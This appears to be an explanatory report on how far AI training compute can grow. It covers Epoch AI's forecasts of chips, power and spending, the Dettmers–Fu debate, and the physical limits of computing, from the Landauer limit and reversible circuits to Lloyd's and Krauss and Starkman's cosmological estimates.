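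Epoch AI assumed that the number of tokens grows in proportion to the number of parameters, N, and the number of layers as the cube root of N. Under the formula, the minimum training time then grows as N^(4/3). Since compute grows as N², a run with ten times the compute has a minimum time 4.6 times as long, no matter how many chips the lab buys. If larger models can make good use of larger batches, as some researchers conjecture, the factor is closer to three.

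Engineers can still reduce the delays, for example by putting more chips in each server or connecting servers more directly. Halving the time per layer would raise the ceiling 2.8-fold, which would allow about eight more months of growth at the present rate. Epoch AI estimates that the ceiling is 15 to 500 times its forecast for 2030, and fivefold yearly growth would close that gap in roughly two to four years.

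Distance between data centres limits training less than the volume of data they must exchange, because sites need to exchange results only once per batch. Light takes 55 milliseconds to go round an 11,000-kilometre loop of optical fibre. Two trips per batch would still allow 240 million batches in 300 days, enough for a run of about 6 × 10^31 FLOP. But with a single 2024 network switch, each exchange for a 16-trillion-parameter model would take five seconds, so the sites would need connections at least about a hundred times faster. Epoch AI thought these would be affordable compared with the cost of the chips.

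### How the forecast has fared

Epoch AI's 2025 report, which Google DeepMind commissioned, gave a slightly lower figure of 10^29 FLOP by 2030, requiring about 10 gigawatts of power and about $200 billion worth of computers. It treated investors' willingness to pay as the largest uncertainty. Growth could slow and still meet both forecasts, since fivefold yearly growth from Grok 4 would reach 10^29 FLOP in late 2028 and 2 × 10^29 in the spring of 2029.

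The forecast for chips has been accurate so far. The 2024 study forecast that manufacturers would produce 30 to 100 percent more AI chips each year, and that each generation would be faster by the equivalent of 44 percent a year. Together these imply that new capacity would grow between 1.9-fold and 2.9-fold a year, and it has actually grown 2.5-fold. Epoch AI also identified the right shortages. Its *Data Insights* reported in March 2026 that packaging and high-bandwidth memory, rather than the processors themselves, had limited production in 2025. There are hints that growth in new capacity has slowed further, but Epoch AI does not find them statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next chips.

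Epoch AI's assumption about how labs would use their chips has held up less well. Its 8-gigawatt estimate is based on the leading company using 80 percent of its AI capacity for a single training run. By 2025, reports suggested that developers were using 60 to 80 percent of their compute to serve users. Demand has risen since, and the hourly price of an AI chip rose about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. If 30 percent of capacity went to training, the largest run would be less than half the size Epoch AI estimated for the same chips.

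Companies have obtained power faster than the grid delays suggested by securing their own supply. Musk announced in January 2026 that Colossus 2, xAI's new site in Memphis, had passed one gigawatt. According to a Kyrgyz news report, 24.kg's *Компания Маска первая в мире преодолела порог в 1 гигаватт вычислений* (2026), the local grid could not supply the site, so xAI bought a mothballed power station in Mississippi and ordered another from abroad. Musk's figure may have overstated the computing in place at the time. Epoch AI estimates that the site had 280,000 H100 equivalents that month, which would need about 0.3 gigawatts at OpenAI's ratio of power to computing. But by November it had 1.5 million and was the largest known AI data centre. Companies can now build a gigawatt site in about two years.

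OpenAI's plans are also ahead of the 2024 forecast, in which the leading company could have about 10 gigawatts by 2030. OpenAI had 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and internally expected to reach "low double-digit" gigawatts in 2027.

Even so, the computing capacity of the largest data centre is growing more slowly than fivefold a year. It has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or 3.3-fold a year. Epoch AI expects the largest site by January 2028 to be Meta's Hyperion, with 3.7 million H100 equivalents. That would slow the growth to about 2.2-fold a year. Sites take two years to build, so few unexpected ones can open before then.

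A run on the fivefold trend would have occupied all of Colossus 2 for about three months in late 2026, and one in January 2028 would occupy all of Hyperion for seven months. These rough estimates assume that training achieves 40 percent of an H100's speed of about 10^15 operations per second on 16-bit numbers. Labs could halve these times by using 8-bit numbers, or they could divide the run among several sites, as Google reportedly did for its Gemini Ultra model. Without such measures, runs on the trend would reach the nine-month limit on run length during 2028.

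Spending has kept pace so far. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* puts the growth at fourfold a year, and at threefold for OpenAI. The firms that build most of the data centres are closer to their financial limits. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending at Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter, after which they would have to borrow, sell shares or draw on savings to expand further. If spending stopped growing, better chips would still increase new capacity by about half each year.

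### Dettmers and Fu on the physical limits

Some researchers expect growth to end much sooner. In *Why AGI Will Not Happen*, an essay of December 2025, Tim Dettmers of Carnegie Mellon University argued that scaling had perhaps one or two years left. His argument starts from the physical fact that a processor has to fetch data before it can use them. As arithmetic becomes more efficient, moving the data takes a growing share of the resources. He thought that graphics processors had reached their best performance for the price around 2018, and that later gains came from features that designers can add only once, such as lower-precision numbers and circuits for multiplying matrices. Each equal step in ability also requires multiplying the resources, so when hardware stops improving, the next step soon becomes prohibitively expensive.

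Dan Fu, of the University of California, San Diego, and the company Together AI, replied the same month in *Yes, AGI Can Happen*. He accepted that there are physical limits but thought present systems were far from them. Leading training runs were getting only about 20 percent of their chips' theoretical peak performance, although earlier runs had achieved twice that. Models also lagged behind hardware, because a new model had been trained on a cluster built a year or more earlier. Much larger clusters of newer chips were already going into service, but their effect on models had yet to appear.

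The evidence since then supports Fu on timing. Chip performance per dollar has kept growing, even excluding gains from lower-precision numbers, which is hard to reconcile with a peak in 2018. The largest data centre tripled in size in the year after Dettmers wrote, and Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has kept rising.

However, the untapped gains Fu describes could sustain fivefold yearly growth only briefly. A training run's use of its chips can double about once, which would sustain that growth for five months. A tenfold gain from all sources combined would sustain it for seventeen months. Dettmers is right that such gains run out, but his conclusion holds only if nothing replaces them. Chip makers are still expanding capacity 2.5-fold a year, and a lab whose largest run grew only at that rate would need two and a half years for each further tenfold increase.

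## Computing on all the energy that reaches Earth

The amount of computing the planet could support in a year equals the number of operations computers perform per joule of energy multiplied by the number of joules available to them that year. (A one-watt device uses one joule per second.) Chip makers can still raise the first number a good deal, and power companies can do the same for the second, but both numbers have physical limits.

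### Why erasing a bit gives off heat

A bit of memory is a physical system with two stable states, which stand for 0 and 1. Erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Since both starting states end as 0, nobody can tell afterward which one the bit was in. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, showed in 1961 that this loss of information must release at least a certain amount of heat.

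Erasing a bit releases heat because it lowers the bit's entropy, which measures how many states a system could be in. A bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1 has an entropy of k ln 2, where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin. After erasure only one state is possible, so the entropy is zero. Under the second law of thermodynamics, total entropy cannot fall on average, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. They gain it as heat, which is at least kT ln 2 at absolute temperature T. This minimum is called the Landauer limit. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, it is about 3 × 10^-21 joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10^20 bits.

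This argument does not depend on the material of the memory, so engineers cannot escape the limit with a new kind of transistor, as they did with the leaking insulation under the gate. It does assume that the memory's two states are alike. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025), a review of the experiments, describes a memory with unequal states that took less work than kT ln 2 to erase. If one state leaves a particle more room to move, resetting the memory to that state makes the particle's position less certain, which offsets part of the lost information. The saving disappears when someone next stores data in the tighter state.

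Nobody tested Landauer's principle for fifty years because the heat is too small to measure directly. According to *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap* (2014), tests became possible once physicists could calculate the heat from a particle's path and the forces on it. A group in Lyon reported such a test in 2012, and Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto give the full account in *Information and thermodynamics* (2015).

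Their memory was a silica bead in water, two thousandths of a millimetre wide. A laser beam jumping 10,000 times a second between two points created two neighbouring energy valleys that could hold the bead, one for 0 and one for 1. At high laser power, the bead would have needed about 50 minutes to cross the ridge between them by chance. To erase the bit, the physicists lowered the ridge, moved the water to drag the bead towards the 0 valley, and raised the ridge again. In their well-tuned runs, the bead ended up at 0 at least 95 percent of the time, wherever it had started.

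They repeated this a few hundred times at each setting. The slower they dragged the bead, the less heat it gave off on average. A ten-second drag produced about 1.5 kT. The fitted curve levels off at 0.72 kT for infinitely slow erasure, which agrees with the Landauer limit of 0.69 kT to within the measurement error of about 0.15 kT. In some single runs the bead gave off less heat than the limit because water molecules happened to knock it the right way, but the limit applies only to the average.

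### What silicon chips could reach

Almost all digital chips use CMOS, the standard way of building circuits from silicon transistors. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates the maximum number of operations per joule that such chips could ever perform. The estimate is for operations on 4-bit numbers, the shortest in serious use for AI, because operations on longer numbers take more energy.

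Their calculation has two main parts. Each operation flips some number of transistors, and each flip also charges a piece of wire. The energy per operation is therefore roughly

switches × (energy per switch + wire capacitance per metre × wire length × voltage²).

| Quantity | Most favourable value | Least favourable value |
|---|---|---|
| Switches per operation | 30 | 3,000 |
| Energy per switch (joules) | 3 × 10^-20 | 10^-18 |
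| Wire capacitance (farads per metre) | 2 × 10^-11 | 2 × 10^-10 |
| Wire length per switch (nanometres) | 12.5 | 190 |
| Supply voltage (volts) | 0.1 | 0.6 |

The lowest number of switches comes from a circuit that multiplies two 4-bit numbers. It needs about 300 transistors, and a tenth of them switch in a typical cycle. Real chips also need circuits to direct the work. Ho and colleagues estimate that these circuits multiply the transistor count in Nvidia's H100 by about ten.

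Even the most favourable energy per switch is ten times the Landauer limit. The thermal motion of electrons would often flip a transistor that held its state with only the Landauer limit's worth of energy. Reliable storage takes 10 to 100 times the limit, and an ordinary chip turns nearly all of that energy into heat at every switch.

Wires matter so much because a modern chip contains kilometres of them, and a metre of wire takes up about as much charge per volt as it did two decades ago, whereas smaller transistors take less energy to switch. For the H100, Ho and colleagues estimate about 240 nanometres of wire per transistor. Charging and discharging that length at 0.7 volts takes about 2.4 × 10^-17 joules, some 8,000 times the Landauer limit. Sending data over longer distances takes far more energy, and moving a single bit across a chip takes about four times as much as an entire 16-bit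 operation.

Each way of improving the wires has a drawback. Thinner wires have more resistance, which slows signals. Better insulation could cut the capacitance by a factor of four at most, and the best insulating materials are often too brittle to survive manufacturing. Spacing the wires further apart would make signals travel further, and even light covers only 16 centimetres per cycle at the H100's clock speed. Lowering the voltage would help most, but the leakage that stopped voltages from falling in the mid-2000s is still an obstacle.

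At today's voltages, leakage itself wastes little energy. An H100 built from older flat transistors would lose about 520 watts to leakage, but the newer fin-shaped transistors together lose about 0.01 watts.

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew random values from all these ranges. The typical result was 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, uncertain by about a factor of five either way. To compare this with the H100's 1.4 × 10^12 sixteen-bit operations per joule, they assumed that an operation on numbers four times as long takes sixteen times the energy. On that assumption, the limit is 207 times the H100's efficiency. It may still be too high, because they counted only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuits, not the long ones to memory.

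Forethought, a group that studies the effects of AI, gives a figure of about 10^13 operations per joule for newer chips in a rough note, *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025). The limit is still 470 times higher if those are 4-bit operations, or about 120 times higher if they are 8-bit. Chips therefore got only a little closer to the limit in the two years after the H100's release.

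The energy efficiency of graphics processors has doubled about every 2.7 years, and at that rate a 200-fold gain takes 21 years. Better manufacturing alone would take longer. Lee (2026) reports in *We Thought Computer Chips Were Running Out of Room* that IBM's newest process is up to 70 percent more efficient than the one it announced in 2021. At IBM's pace, a 200-fold gain would take ten more steps of that size, or fifty years, so most of the gain will have to come from better circuit design.

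The limit also sets a minimum price for computing. At 2023 prices, five years of electricity for an H100 cost about $3,000, a tenth of the price of the chip. Even if chips became almost free, users would still have to pay for electricity, and after a 200-fold gain in efficiency, only cheaper power could reduce that bill.

Another technology might come closer to the Landauer limit. Forethought assumes about ten erasures per 8-bit operation, which would allow 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, over a million times more than 2025 chips. This is optimistic for any machine that erases bits. With 30 switches per operation, each using ten times the Landauer limit, the figure falls to about 10^18, even without counting the energy used by wires.

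Individual devices can get close to the Landauer limit. *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'* (Amir, 2026) describes a superconducting memory bit that would use an estimated five times that limit. It works at −269 °C, where the limit is about 70 times lower than at room temperature, but refrigeration cancels this advantage. Even a perfect refrigerator needs about 70 joules to pump each joule of heat from that temperature to room temperature, which brings the total back to five times the room-temperature limit. Real refrigerators need several times more energy.

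### Computing without erasing

The Landauer limit applies only to lost information, so a computer that never lost any could in principle go below it. Ordinary arithmetic routinely loses information. If a circuit adds 2 and 2 and keeps only the 4, the inputs can no longer be recovered, because 1 and 3 give the same result. Landauer considered keeping a record of every step but gave up on the idea, because the records would soon fill the memory.

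His colleague Charles Bennett found a way to avoid this in 1973, as Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025) recounts. The computer runs the calculation forwards, copies the answer, and then runs it backwards. Each backward step undoes a record instead of erasing it, so the memory ends up holding only the original data and the answer. The simplest form of this method doubles the running time.

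Avoiding Landauer's cost would hardly affect present chips, since their transistors use about a million times as much when they switch. Thornton (2026), in *RENESIS*, gives a more practical reason to make circuits reversible. An ordinary circuit connects a wire abruptly to the full supply voltage, which wastes ½CV² as heat (C is the capacitance and V the voltage), and later dumps the stored charge to ground. An adiabatic circuit raises the voltage gradually over a time t. If R is the resistance of the path, the loss is only

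(RC/t) × CV²,

and when the voltage comes down again the charge flows back into the power supply. To return the charge, however, the circuit must still hold the information that determined where it went. If a gate has erased that information, the charge has no way back and the circuit loses all of its energy. Reversible logic therefore starts to save energy about a million times sooner than the Landauer limit alone would suggest.

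Reversible circuits save energy by running slowly, and they need more hardware. Taking twice as long over each operation halves the energy it uses, but current also leaks for longer, so below a certain speed the total loss rises again. Most designs carry every signal on a pair of wires, which roughly doubles the number of transistors, and they need several power supplies whose voltages rise and fall in turn. Thornton does not expect reversible circuits to replace general-purpose processors, but sees a use for them in simple calculations that repeat endlessly.

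AI might fit that description, because many chips can share the work. Hannah Earley, a founder of the London company Vaire Computing, told FirstPrinciples that a chip running at half speed draws a quarter of the power, so two of them can do the same work as one full-speed chip using half the electricity.

Saving energy this way would require many more chips. If n chips each run at speed f, and the energy per operation is proportional to f, their total power is proportional to n × f² and their total output to n × f. With a fixed supply of power, f has to fall in proportion to 1/√n, so output grows only as √n. Getting ten times as much computing from the same energy therefore takes a hundred times as many chips, each running at a tenth of the speed. With reversible computing, the supply of chips would become the limit instead of the supply of energy. Slower chips would also make training take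 longer, because many of its steps must run in sequence.

Vaire tested a chip called Ice River in August 2025. It used about 30 percent less energy than a regular chip doing the same calculation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*. Its logic was deliberately simple, mostly circuits that add numbers or shift bits. Earley said in eeNews Europe's *vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50 of energy* that the company had concentrated on energy recycling and would work on the logic in its second chip. A 30 percent saving equals about a year and a half of ordinary efficiency gains, so Ice River is little more than evidence that the principle works.

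In *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic*, DeBenedictis (2026) counts about a dozen programmes that have built adiabatic test chips. Many of the chips worked as planned, but none led to a commercial product. He attributes this mainly to the inductors, the coils that hold the energy between one use and the next, because they waste too much of it. He proposes superconducting inductors instead, and calculates that a single layer of them could serve a small chip that controls a quantum computer at −269 °C, but a leading AI chip would need hundreds of layers.

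### One percent of the planet's energy

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI, caps the world's computing at 2 × 10^38 FLOP a year. This cap is the efficiency limit for CMOS chips multiplied by 5 × 10^22 joules a year, which is 1 percent of the energy Earth radiates into space. Earth radiates about as much energy as it receives from the Sun, so this is also about 1 percent of incoming sunlight.

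| Case | Energy (joules per year) | Operations per joule | FLOP per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 × 10^20, all the energy people use today | 1.6 × 10^14 | 8.6 × 10^34 |
| Central | 5 × 10^22, 1% of Earth's energy | about 4 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^38 |
| High | 5 × 10^24, all of Earth's energy | 10^17 | 5 × 10^41 |

One percent of the energy that reaches Earth is a hundred times as much as humanity now uses for everything. Solar panels that turn a fifth of the sunlight into electricity would have to cover at least 5 percent of the Earth's surface to supply that much, an area equal to a sixth of the land.

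If training runs keep growing fivefold a year from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025, they will reach the central limit after

log(2 × 10^38 ÷ 5 × 10^26) ÷ log 5 = 16.6 years,

or early in 2042. The low limit would stop them in 2037 and the high one around the end of 2046. The two differ by a factor of almost six million, yet fivefold growth covers the distance in under ten years. Better estimates of the ceiling would therefore change the date very little. The limit is in 4-bit operations, and counting in 16-bit operations would bring the date forward by less than two years.

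At the H100's peak efficiency, a run of Grok 4's size takes about 4 × 10^14 joules, and the central limit assumes over 100 million times as much energy. With efficiency already at its limit, the last year of fivefold growth would require adding computers that draw about 1,300 terawatts, eighty times the world's present energy use. Factory capacity and money would run out long before that, so the dates above are not forecasts. If the largest run grew only 2.5-fold a year, the recent growth rate of chip supply, it would reach the central limit in 29 years.

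### Waste heat and data centres in orbit

*GATE* limits computing to 1 percent of the energy that reaches Earth because of heat. A computer turns nearly all its electricity into heat, and the Earth can lose heat only by radiating it into space. The energy a body radiates is proportional to the fourth power of its absolute temperature, so to radiate 1 percent more, the Earth would have to warm by about a quarter of a percent, or 0.75 °C from the 300 kelvin used in *GATE*. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which traps heat, so the real warming would be larger. If computers added as much heat as the Earth now receives from the Sun, the same formula gives a rise of 57 °C. At fivefold yearly growth, the heat from computing would rise from 1 percent to that level in less than three years.

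How much heat computing adds to the Earth depends on its energy source. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the ground anyway, so they add little heat unless they are darker than what they cover. Nuclear power, fossil fuels and sunlight beamed down from space add their full output as heat.

Data centres in orbit would keep their heat off the planet. They would also have no clouds to block sunlight and, in suitable orbits, almost no night. But with no air or water to carry heat away, they would have to radiate all of it. A flat panel at 300 kelvin radiates about 920 watts per square metre, counting both sides, so a one-gigawatt data centre would need more than a square kilometre of radiators, plus several square kilometres of solar panels. Hotter radiators could be smaller. Moving to orbit would not change the limits on operations per joule.

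### How much room is left

Forethought combined limits on hardware and software to estimate how far AI could advance if people did nothing to slow it. It measured this progress in effective compute, which counts better algorithms as extra computing. A method that does the same work with half the operations counts as a doubling of compute.

| Source of growth | Orders of magnitude left | Basis of the estimate |
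|---|---|---|
| Better CMOS chips | about 2 | the 200-fold limit from Ho and colleagues |
| Chips near the Landauer limit | about 6, including those 2 | ten erasures per operation |
| More chips, using energy captured on Earth | about 5 | AI's share of electricity grows 100-fold, total energy 3,000-fold |
| More chips, using all the Sun's output | 9 more | a further billionfold growth in energy |
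| Better software | about 12 | a comparison with human learning |

The total is 23 orders of magnitude on Earth and 32 with the whole Sun. The figure for energy on Earth holds up fairly well. The world uses about 10^20 joules of electricity a year, and AI used 0.1 to 0.3 percent of that, so a 300,000-fold increase gives 3 to 9 × 10^22 joules a year. This is close to the 1 percent of the energy that reaches Earth in *GATE*.

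Gaining nine orders of magnitude by capturing all the Sun's output is physically possible but a remote engineering prospect. A shell that caught all the Sun's light at the Earth's distance would have 550 million times the surface area of the Earth, and a signal would take 17 minutes to cross it. Even with that much energy, some searches would be too long to finish. At Forethought's figure of 3 × 10^19 operations per joule, the Sun's whole output would power about 4 × 10^53 operations a year. Trying every 40-character password, at one operation each, would still take more than 10^25 years.

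Software is the largest item in the table and has the weakest support. Forethought starts from an estimate that a person's brain performs 10^24 FLOP while growing up and learning. It assumes that training GPT-6, which did not yet exist, would take 10^29 FLOP, and that each operation would be as useful as one in a brain. Matching the brain's efficiency would then cut training compute by five orders of magnitude. Forethought adds another 4 to 10 because it judges the brain to be far from ideal, given that people spend little of their lives in focused study, could have better learning material, and have brains that evolved within biological constraints. The estimate of 12 is the midpoint of the resulting range, 9 to 15.

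OpenAI has since released GPT-6, but the largest training run of known size is still Grok 4's, which was 200 times smaller than the assumed run. Using Grok 4's run instead cuts the gap to the brain from 5 orders of magnitude to 2.7. The brain's figure of 10^24 is also uncertain. Kurzweil's estimate of the brain's speed would make that figure 20 times higher and reduce the gap to 1.4 orders. The estimate also doesn't count the evolution that shaped the brain a child starts with.

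*GATE* gives a far lower estimate than Forethought of how much software can still improve. Its table of defaults lists a factor of 10,000 and its explanation gives 100,000, with a range from 50 to 10^8. The top of that range is ten thousand times below Forethought's estimate. Epoch AI calls the figure highly speculative, and its own arguments lead to widely different results. One is based on the least computing that could train a program to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, which implies possible savings of ten orders of magnitude. It relies on a theoretical minimum of 40,000 parameters, and nobody has trained a network that small to do the job well. Another argument is that algorithms have improved by about four orders of magnitude since 2014 and will more likely than not improve by four more. This again extrapolates a trend, though by no more than the improvement already recorded.

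Software improvements also vary by task. For many standard problems, such as sorting a list by comparing its items, programmers already have methods whose running time grows as slowly as theory allows. Improving the software for training AI models by twelve orders of magnitude would not make these problems any faster to solve.

If software contributes four orders of magnitude and chips contribute two, the total on Earth falls from 23 to 11. The disagreement is much smaller when measured in years of growth. If the supply of AI computing kept growing 2.5-fold a year while better algorithms cut the computing needed threefold a year, effective compute would grow 7.5-fold a year. Growth at that rate would use up 11 orders of magnitude in 13 years, 23 in 26 years, and all 32 that are possible with a shell around the Sun in 37 years.

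## The observable universe as a computer

A limit on operations per joule depends on the computer's design. Physicists have also looked for limits that would hold for any design, based only on the computer's energy and size, the speed of light and quantum mechanics. They have applied these limits to a kilogram of matter and to the observable universe.

### How fast a given energy can compute

In quantum mechanics, two states of a system are fully distinguishable if some measurement could always tell them apart. Flipping a bit from 0 to 1 takes a system from one such state to another. In 1998 Margolus and Levitin, in *The maximum speed of dynamical evolution*, proved that a system with average energy E needs at least a time of

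h/4E = πħ/2E

for a change of this kind. Here h is Planck's constant, 6.6 × 10^-34 joule-seconds, ħ is h divided by 2π, and E counts only the energy above the lowest that the system can have. If every elementary operation is such a change, the system can perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second.

Margolus and Levitin treat the state as a blend of components, each with a definite energy. Every component oscillates at a frequency proportional to its energy, and the system becomes fully distinguishable from its starting state when the oscillations cancel exactly. Fast cancellation requires high-energy components, which raise the average. If a share p_n of the blend has energy E_n, the sum that must reach zero is

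S(t) = Σ p_n (cos x_n − i sin x_n), where x_n = E_n t/ħ.

For all x ≥ 0, cos x ≥ 1 − (2/π)(x + sin x). Applying this to every component shows that Re S ≥ 1 − 4Et/h + (2/π) Im S. When S is zero, its real and imaginary parts are both zero, so 4Et/h must be at least 1.

Earlier bounds on computing speed used the spread of a system's energies instead of their average. A tiny share of very high-energy components can make the spread enormous while the average stays low, so those bounds did not rule out very fast computing on little energy. A bit that flips back and forth can reach the Margolus-Levitin limit, while a system that passes through a long series of different states runs at half that rate, about 3 × 10^33 operations per second for each joule. Dividing the energy among more processors does not change the total rate, because each of N processors runs at 1/N of the speed.

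The mathematician Hans Bremermann had proposed a similar limit in 1962. He divided the energy of a mass m, which is mc², by Planck's constant, which gives about 1.4 × 10^50 bits per second for one kilogram. The Margolus-Levitin rate is four times as high. Lloyd notes that limits like Bremermann's concerned the energy needed to communicate a bit, and that critics accused Bremermann of misreading the uncertainty relation between energy and time.

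### One kilogram at the limit

Lloyd applied the theorem to a computer that weighs one kilogram and fills one litre, which he calls the "ultimate laptop". If all its mass counts as usable energy, E is 9.0 × 10^16 joules, and the maximum speed is

2E/πħ = 5.4 × 10^50 operations per second.

A memory with entropy S can hold S/(k ln 2) bits. Lloyd estimated the largest possible entropy by assuming that the whole kilogram turns into radiation. The energy of radiation in a fixed volume grows with the fourth power of its temperature, and 9.0 × 10^16 joules in a litre corresponds to 5.9 × 10^8 kelvin. The entropy of radiation is 4E/3T, which here is 2.0 × 10^8 joules per kelvin, or about 2 × 10^31 bits. Including other kinds of particle would raise the figure only slightly.

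A more general ceiling on memory is the Bekenstein bound, after the physicist Jacob Bekenstein. An object with energy E that fits inside a sphere of radius R can hold at most

2πRE/(ħc ln 2) bits,

where c is the speed of light. For a kilogram in a litre this allows 1.6 × 10^42 bits, some 75 billion times as many as the radiation can hold. Only black holes are known to reach the bound. A kilogram squeezed into a black hole would have a radius of 1.5 × 10^-27 metres, so the bound falls to 4 × 10^16 bits.

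Compressing a computer would help with work that has to run in sequence. Light takes about 10^10 times as long to cross the litre-sized machine as a bit takes to flip, so nearly all its work has to run in parallel. In a black hole, the two times are about equal. However, Lloyd estimates that a one-kilogram black hole would evaporate in about 10^-19 seconds, after performing some 10^32 operations, and physicists do not know whether anyone could program one or read the result.

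These calculations don't show how to build a computer. The litre-sized machine's memory would be a plasma at nearly 600 million degrees, and nobody knows how to contain it, let alone control every particle in it. The machine would also have to correct its errors, and each correction erases a bit, which produces heat that must leave through the surface. Lloyd calculates that the surface could radiate about 7 × 10^40 bits per second, so the computer could tolerate only about one error in ten billion operations. Even then, it would have to absorb and radiate 4 × 10^26 watts, slightly more than the Sun's output and enough to use up its own mass in a quarter of a nanosecond.

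For matter that stays solid, Lloyd gives a much lower figure. A kilogram contains about 10^25 atomic nuclei. If each stored one bit, and electromagnetic forces flipped it 10^15 times a second, the computer would perform 10^40 operations per second. This is a hundredth of the limit that Kurzweil gives for a cold one-kilogram computer. Input and output would still be slow, since reading even 10^23 bits of memory at 10^12 bits per second would take thousands of years.

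### Everything since the Big Bang

In 2002, Lloyd used the same theorem in *Computational capacity of the universe* to estimate how many operations all the matter in the observable universe could have performed so far. The observable universe extends to the horizon, the farthest distance from which light has had time to reach us since the Big Bang.

If the universe has age t, the horizon is roughly a distance ct away and encloses a volume of about (ct)³. Matter of density ρ in that volume has energy ρc² × (ct)³, or ρc⁵t³. Dividing by ħ gives the operations per second, and multiplying by the age gives the total:

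operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ.

With a density of 10^-27 kilograms per cubic metre and an age of 10^10 years, this comes to about 10^120. Lloyd ignores factors such as 2π throughout, so the exponent could be off by one or two.

The formula becomes simpler because the universe is close to its critical density, at which gravity is just strong enough to balance the expansion. That density is about 1/Gt², where G is the gravitational constant. Substituting it for ρ gives

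operations ≈ (t/t_P)²,

where t_P is the Planck time, 5.4 × 10^-44 seconds. The total grows with the square of the age because the matter has had longer to compute, and because more of it has come into view.

Memory would be greatest if all this matter were radiation, as in the laptop. The maximum is then about 10^90 bits, which is roughly the number of operations raised to the three-quarters power. Gravity might store more, up to 10^120 bits if the Bekenstein bound applies to the universe as a whole, but we have no complete quantum theory of gravity to confirm this.

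For comparison, Lloyd made a deliberately high estimate of how many elementary operations all the world's computers had performed in the previous two years. He assumed a billion machines, each running at a billion cycles per second with 100,000 operations per cycle, and got 10^31 in total. If a FLOP takes 10,000 elementary operations, training Grok 4 alone took about half that many.

People often misquote 10^120 as the most computing that could ever happen. Lloyd's calculation covers only the time since the Big Bang. The matter is still here and can go on computing, and by his formula a universe twice as old could have performed four times as many operations. (It is also a minimum of another sort, since a quantum computer that simulated the universe's whole history would need at least that many operations.)

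For a brute-force search, though, the fourfold increase would only raise the number of yes-or-no choices it could cover from 398 to 400.

### How much energy the future holds

Astronomers discovered in 1998 that the expansion of the universe is speeding up, and they call the unknown cause dark energy. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman calculated how much future computing this acceleration allows.

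If dark energy keeps a constant density, distances between galaxies will eventually grow in proportion to e^(Ht), where H is the rate of expansion. A galaxy recedes at a speed proportional to its distance from us. Beyond c/H, about 14 billion light years, it recedes faster than light, and nothing it sends out from then on can reach us.

Suppose that a civilization sends out self-copying machines in all directions at nearly the speed of light. They turn the matter they meet into radiation, perhaps by making tiny black holes that evaporate at once, and beam the energy home. The machines have to get there and the radiation has to get back before expansion separates them for good, so they can use only matter that is now within half the horizon distance. That is an eighth of the volume. On the way home, the expansion also stretches the radiation, which loses seven eighths of its energy on average.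 The civilization therefore collects only 1/64 of the energy of the matter within the horizon:

E = Ω c⁵/(128GH) ≈ 3.5 × 10^67 joules.

Here Ω is matter's share of the universe's total energy, about 0.3. The collected energy is equivalent to the mass of 2 × 10^20 Suns. Accounting for matter's effect on the expansion would roughly double this figure.

The next step is to divide this energy by the cost of erasing a bit. In a universe that expands in this way, the horizon itself gives off a very faint radiation with a temperature of ħH/2πk, or about 2.7 × 10^-30 kelvin. Keeping a computer colder than that would take a constant supply of energy. At this temperature the Landauer limit is 2.6 × 10^-53 joules, so the energy would pay for erasing

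3.5 × 10^67 ÷ 2.6 × 10^-53 ≈ 1.35 × 10^120 bits.

Krauss and Starkman also considered leaving the computers where the matter is and sending back only the answers. This avoids the loss from stretched radiation, but each computer has limited time before it loses contact. Together, they could process about a sixth as much as a central computer.

The close match with Lloyd's 10^120 does not confirm either figure. Both formulas reduce to (t/t_P)², apart from numerical factors, because 1/H happens to be close to the present age of the universe. The figures also differ in what they count, operations for Lloyd and erased bits for Krauss and Starkman.

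### When exponential growth would pass the limits

Krauss and Starkman conclude that Moore's law cannot continue for more than 600 years. They do not show the steps, but log2(1.35 × 10^120) is 399, and about 400 doublings at 18 months each take 600 years. That calculation starts from a single bit. Starting instead from Lloyd's figure of 10^31 operations for all the world's computers leaves 296 doublings, or about 440 years.

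The same arithmetic works for AI training, starting from Grok 4's 5 × 10^26 FLOP in July 2025. At fivefold growth a year, the largest run would reach 10^120 after

log(10^120 ÷ 5 × 10^26) ÷ log 5 = 133 years,

or around 2159. If it doubled every two years, as the number of transistors per chip has done, it would take 310 doublings, or 620 years.

| What performs the operations | Operations | Years at fivefold growth a year | Years at doubling every two years |
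|---|---|---|---|
| 1 kg of ordinary matter, in one year | 3 × 10^47 | 30 | 138 |
| 1 kg at the Margolus-Levitin limit, in one year | 1.7 × 10^58 | 45 | 210 |
| The Earth's mass at the same limit, in one year | 10^83 | 81 | 374 |
| All matter within the horizon, since the Big Bang | 10^120 | 133 | 620 |

These dates assume that a FLOP is one elementary operation. If each FLOP takes 10,000 elementary operations, the dates are about 6 years earlier with fivefold annual growth and about 27 years earlier with doubling every two years.

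Growth could not continue until the last of these dates, because nobody can reach the rest of the universe in time. Once each kilogram computes as fast as physics allows, more computing requires more matter. Machines that leave the Earth in all directions at the speed of light cover a sphere of radius ct after t years, so if matter is spread evenly, the amount within reach grows at most in proportion to t³.

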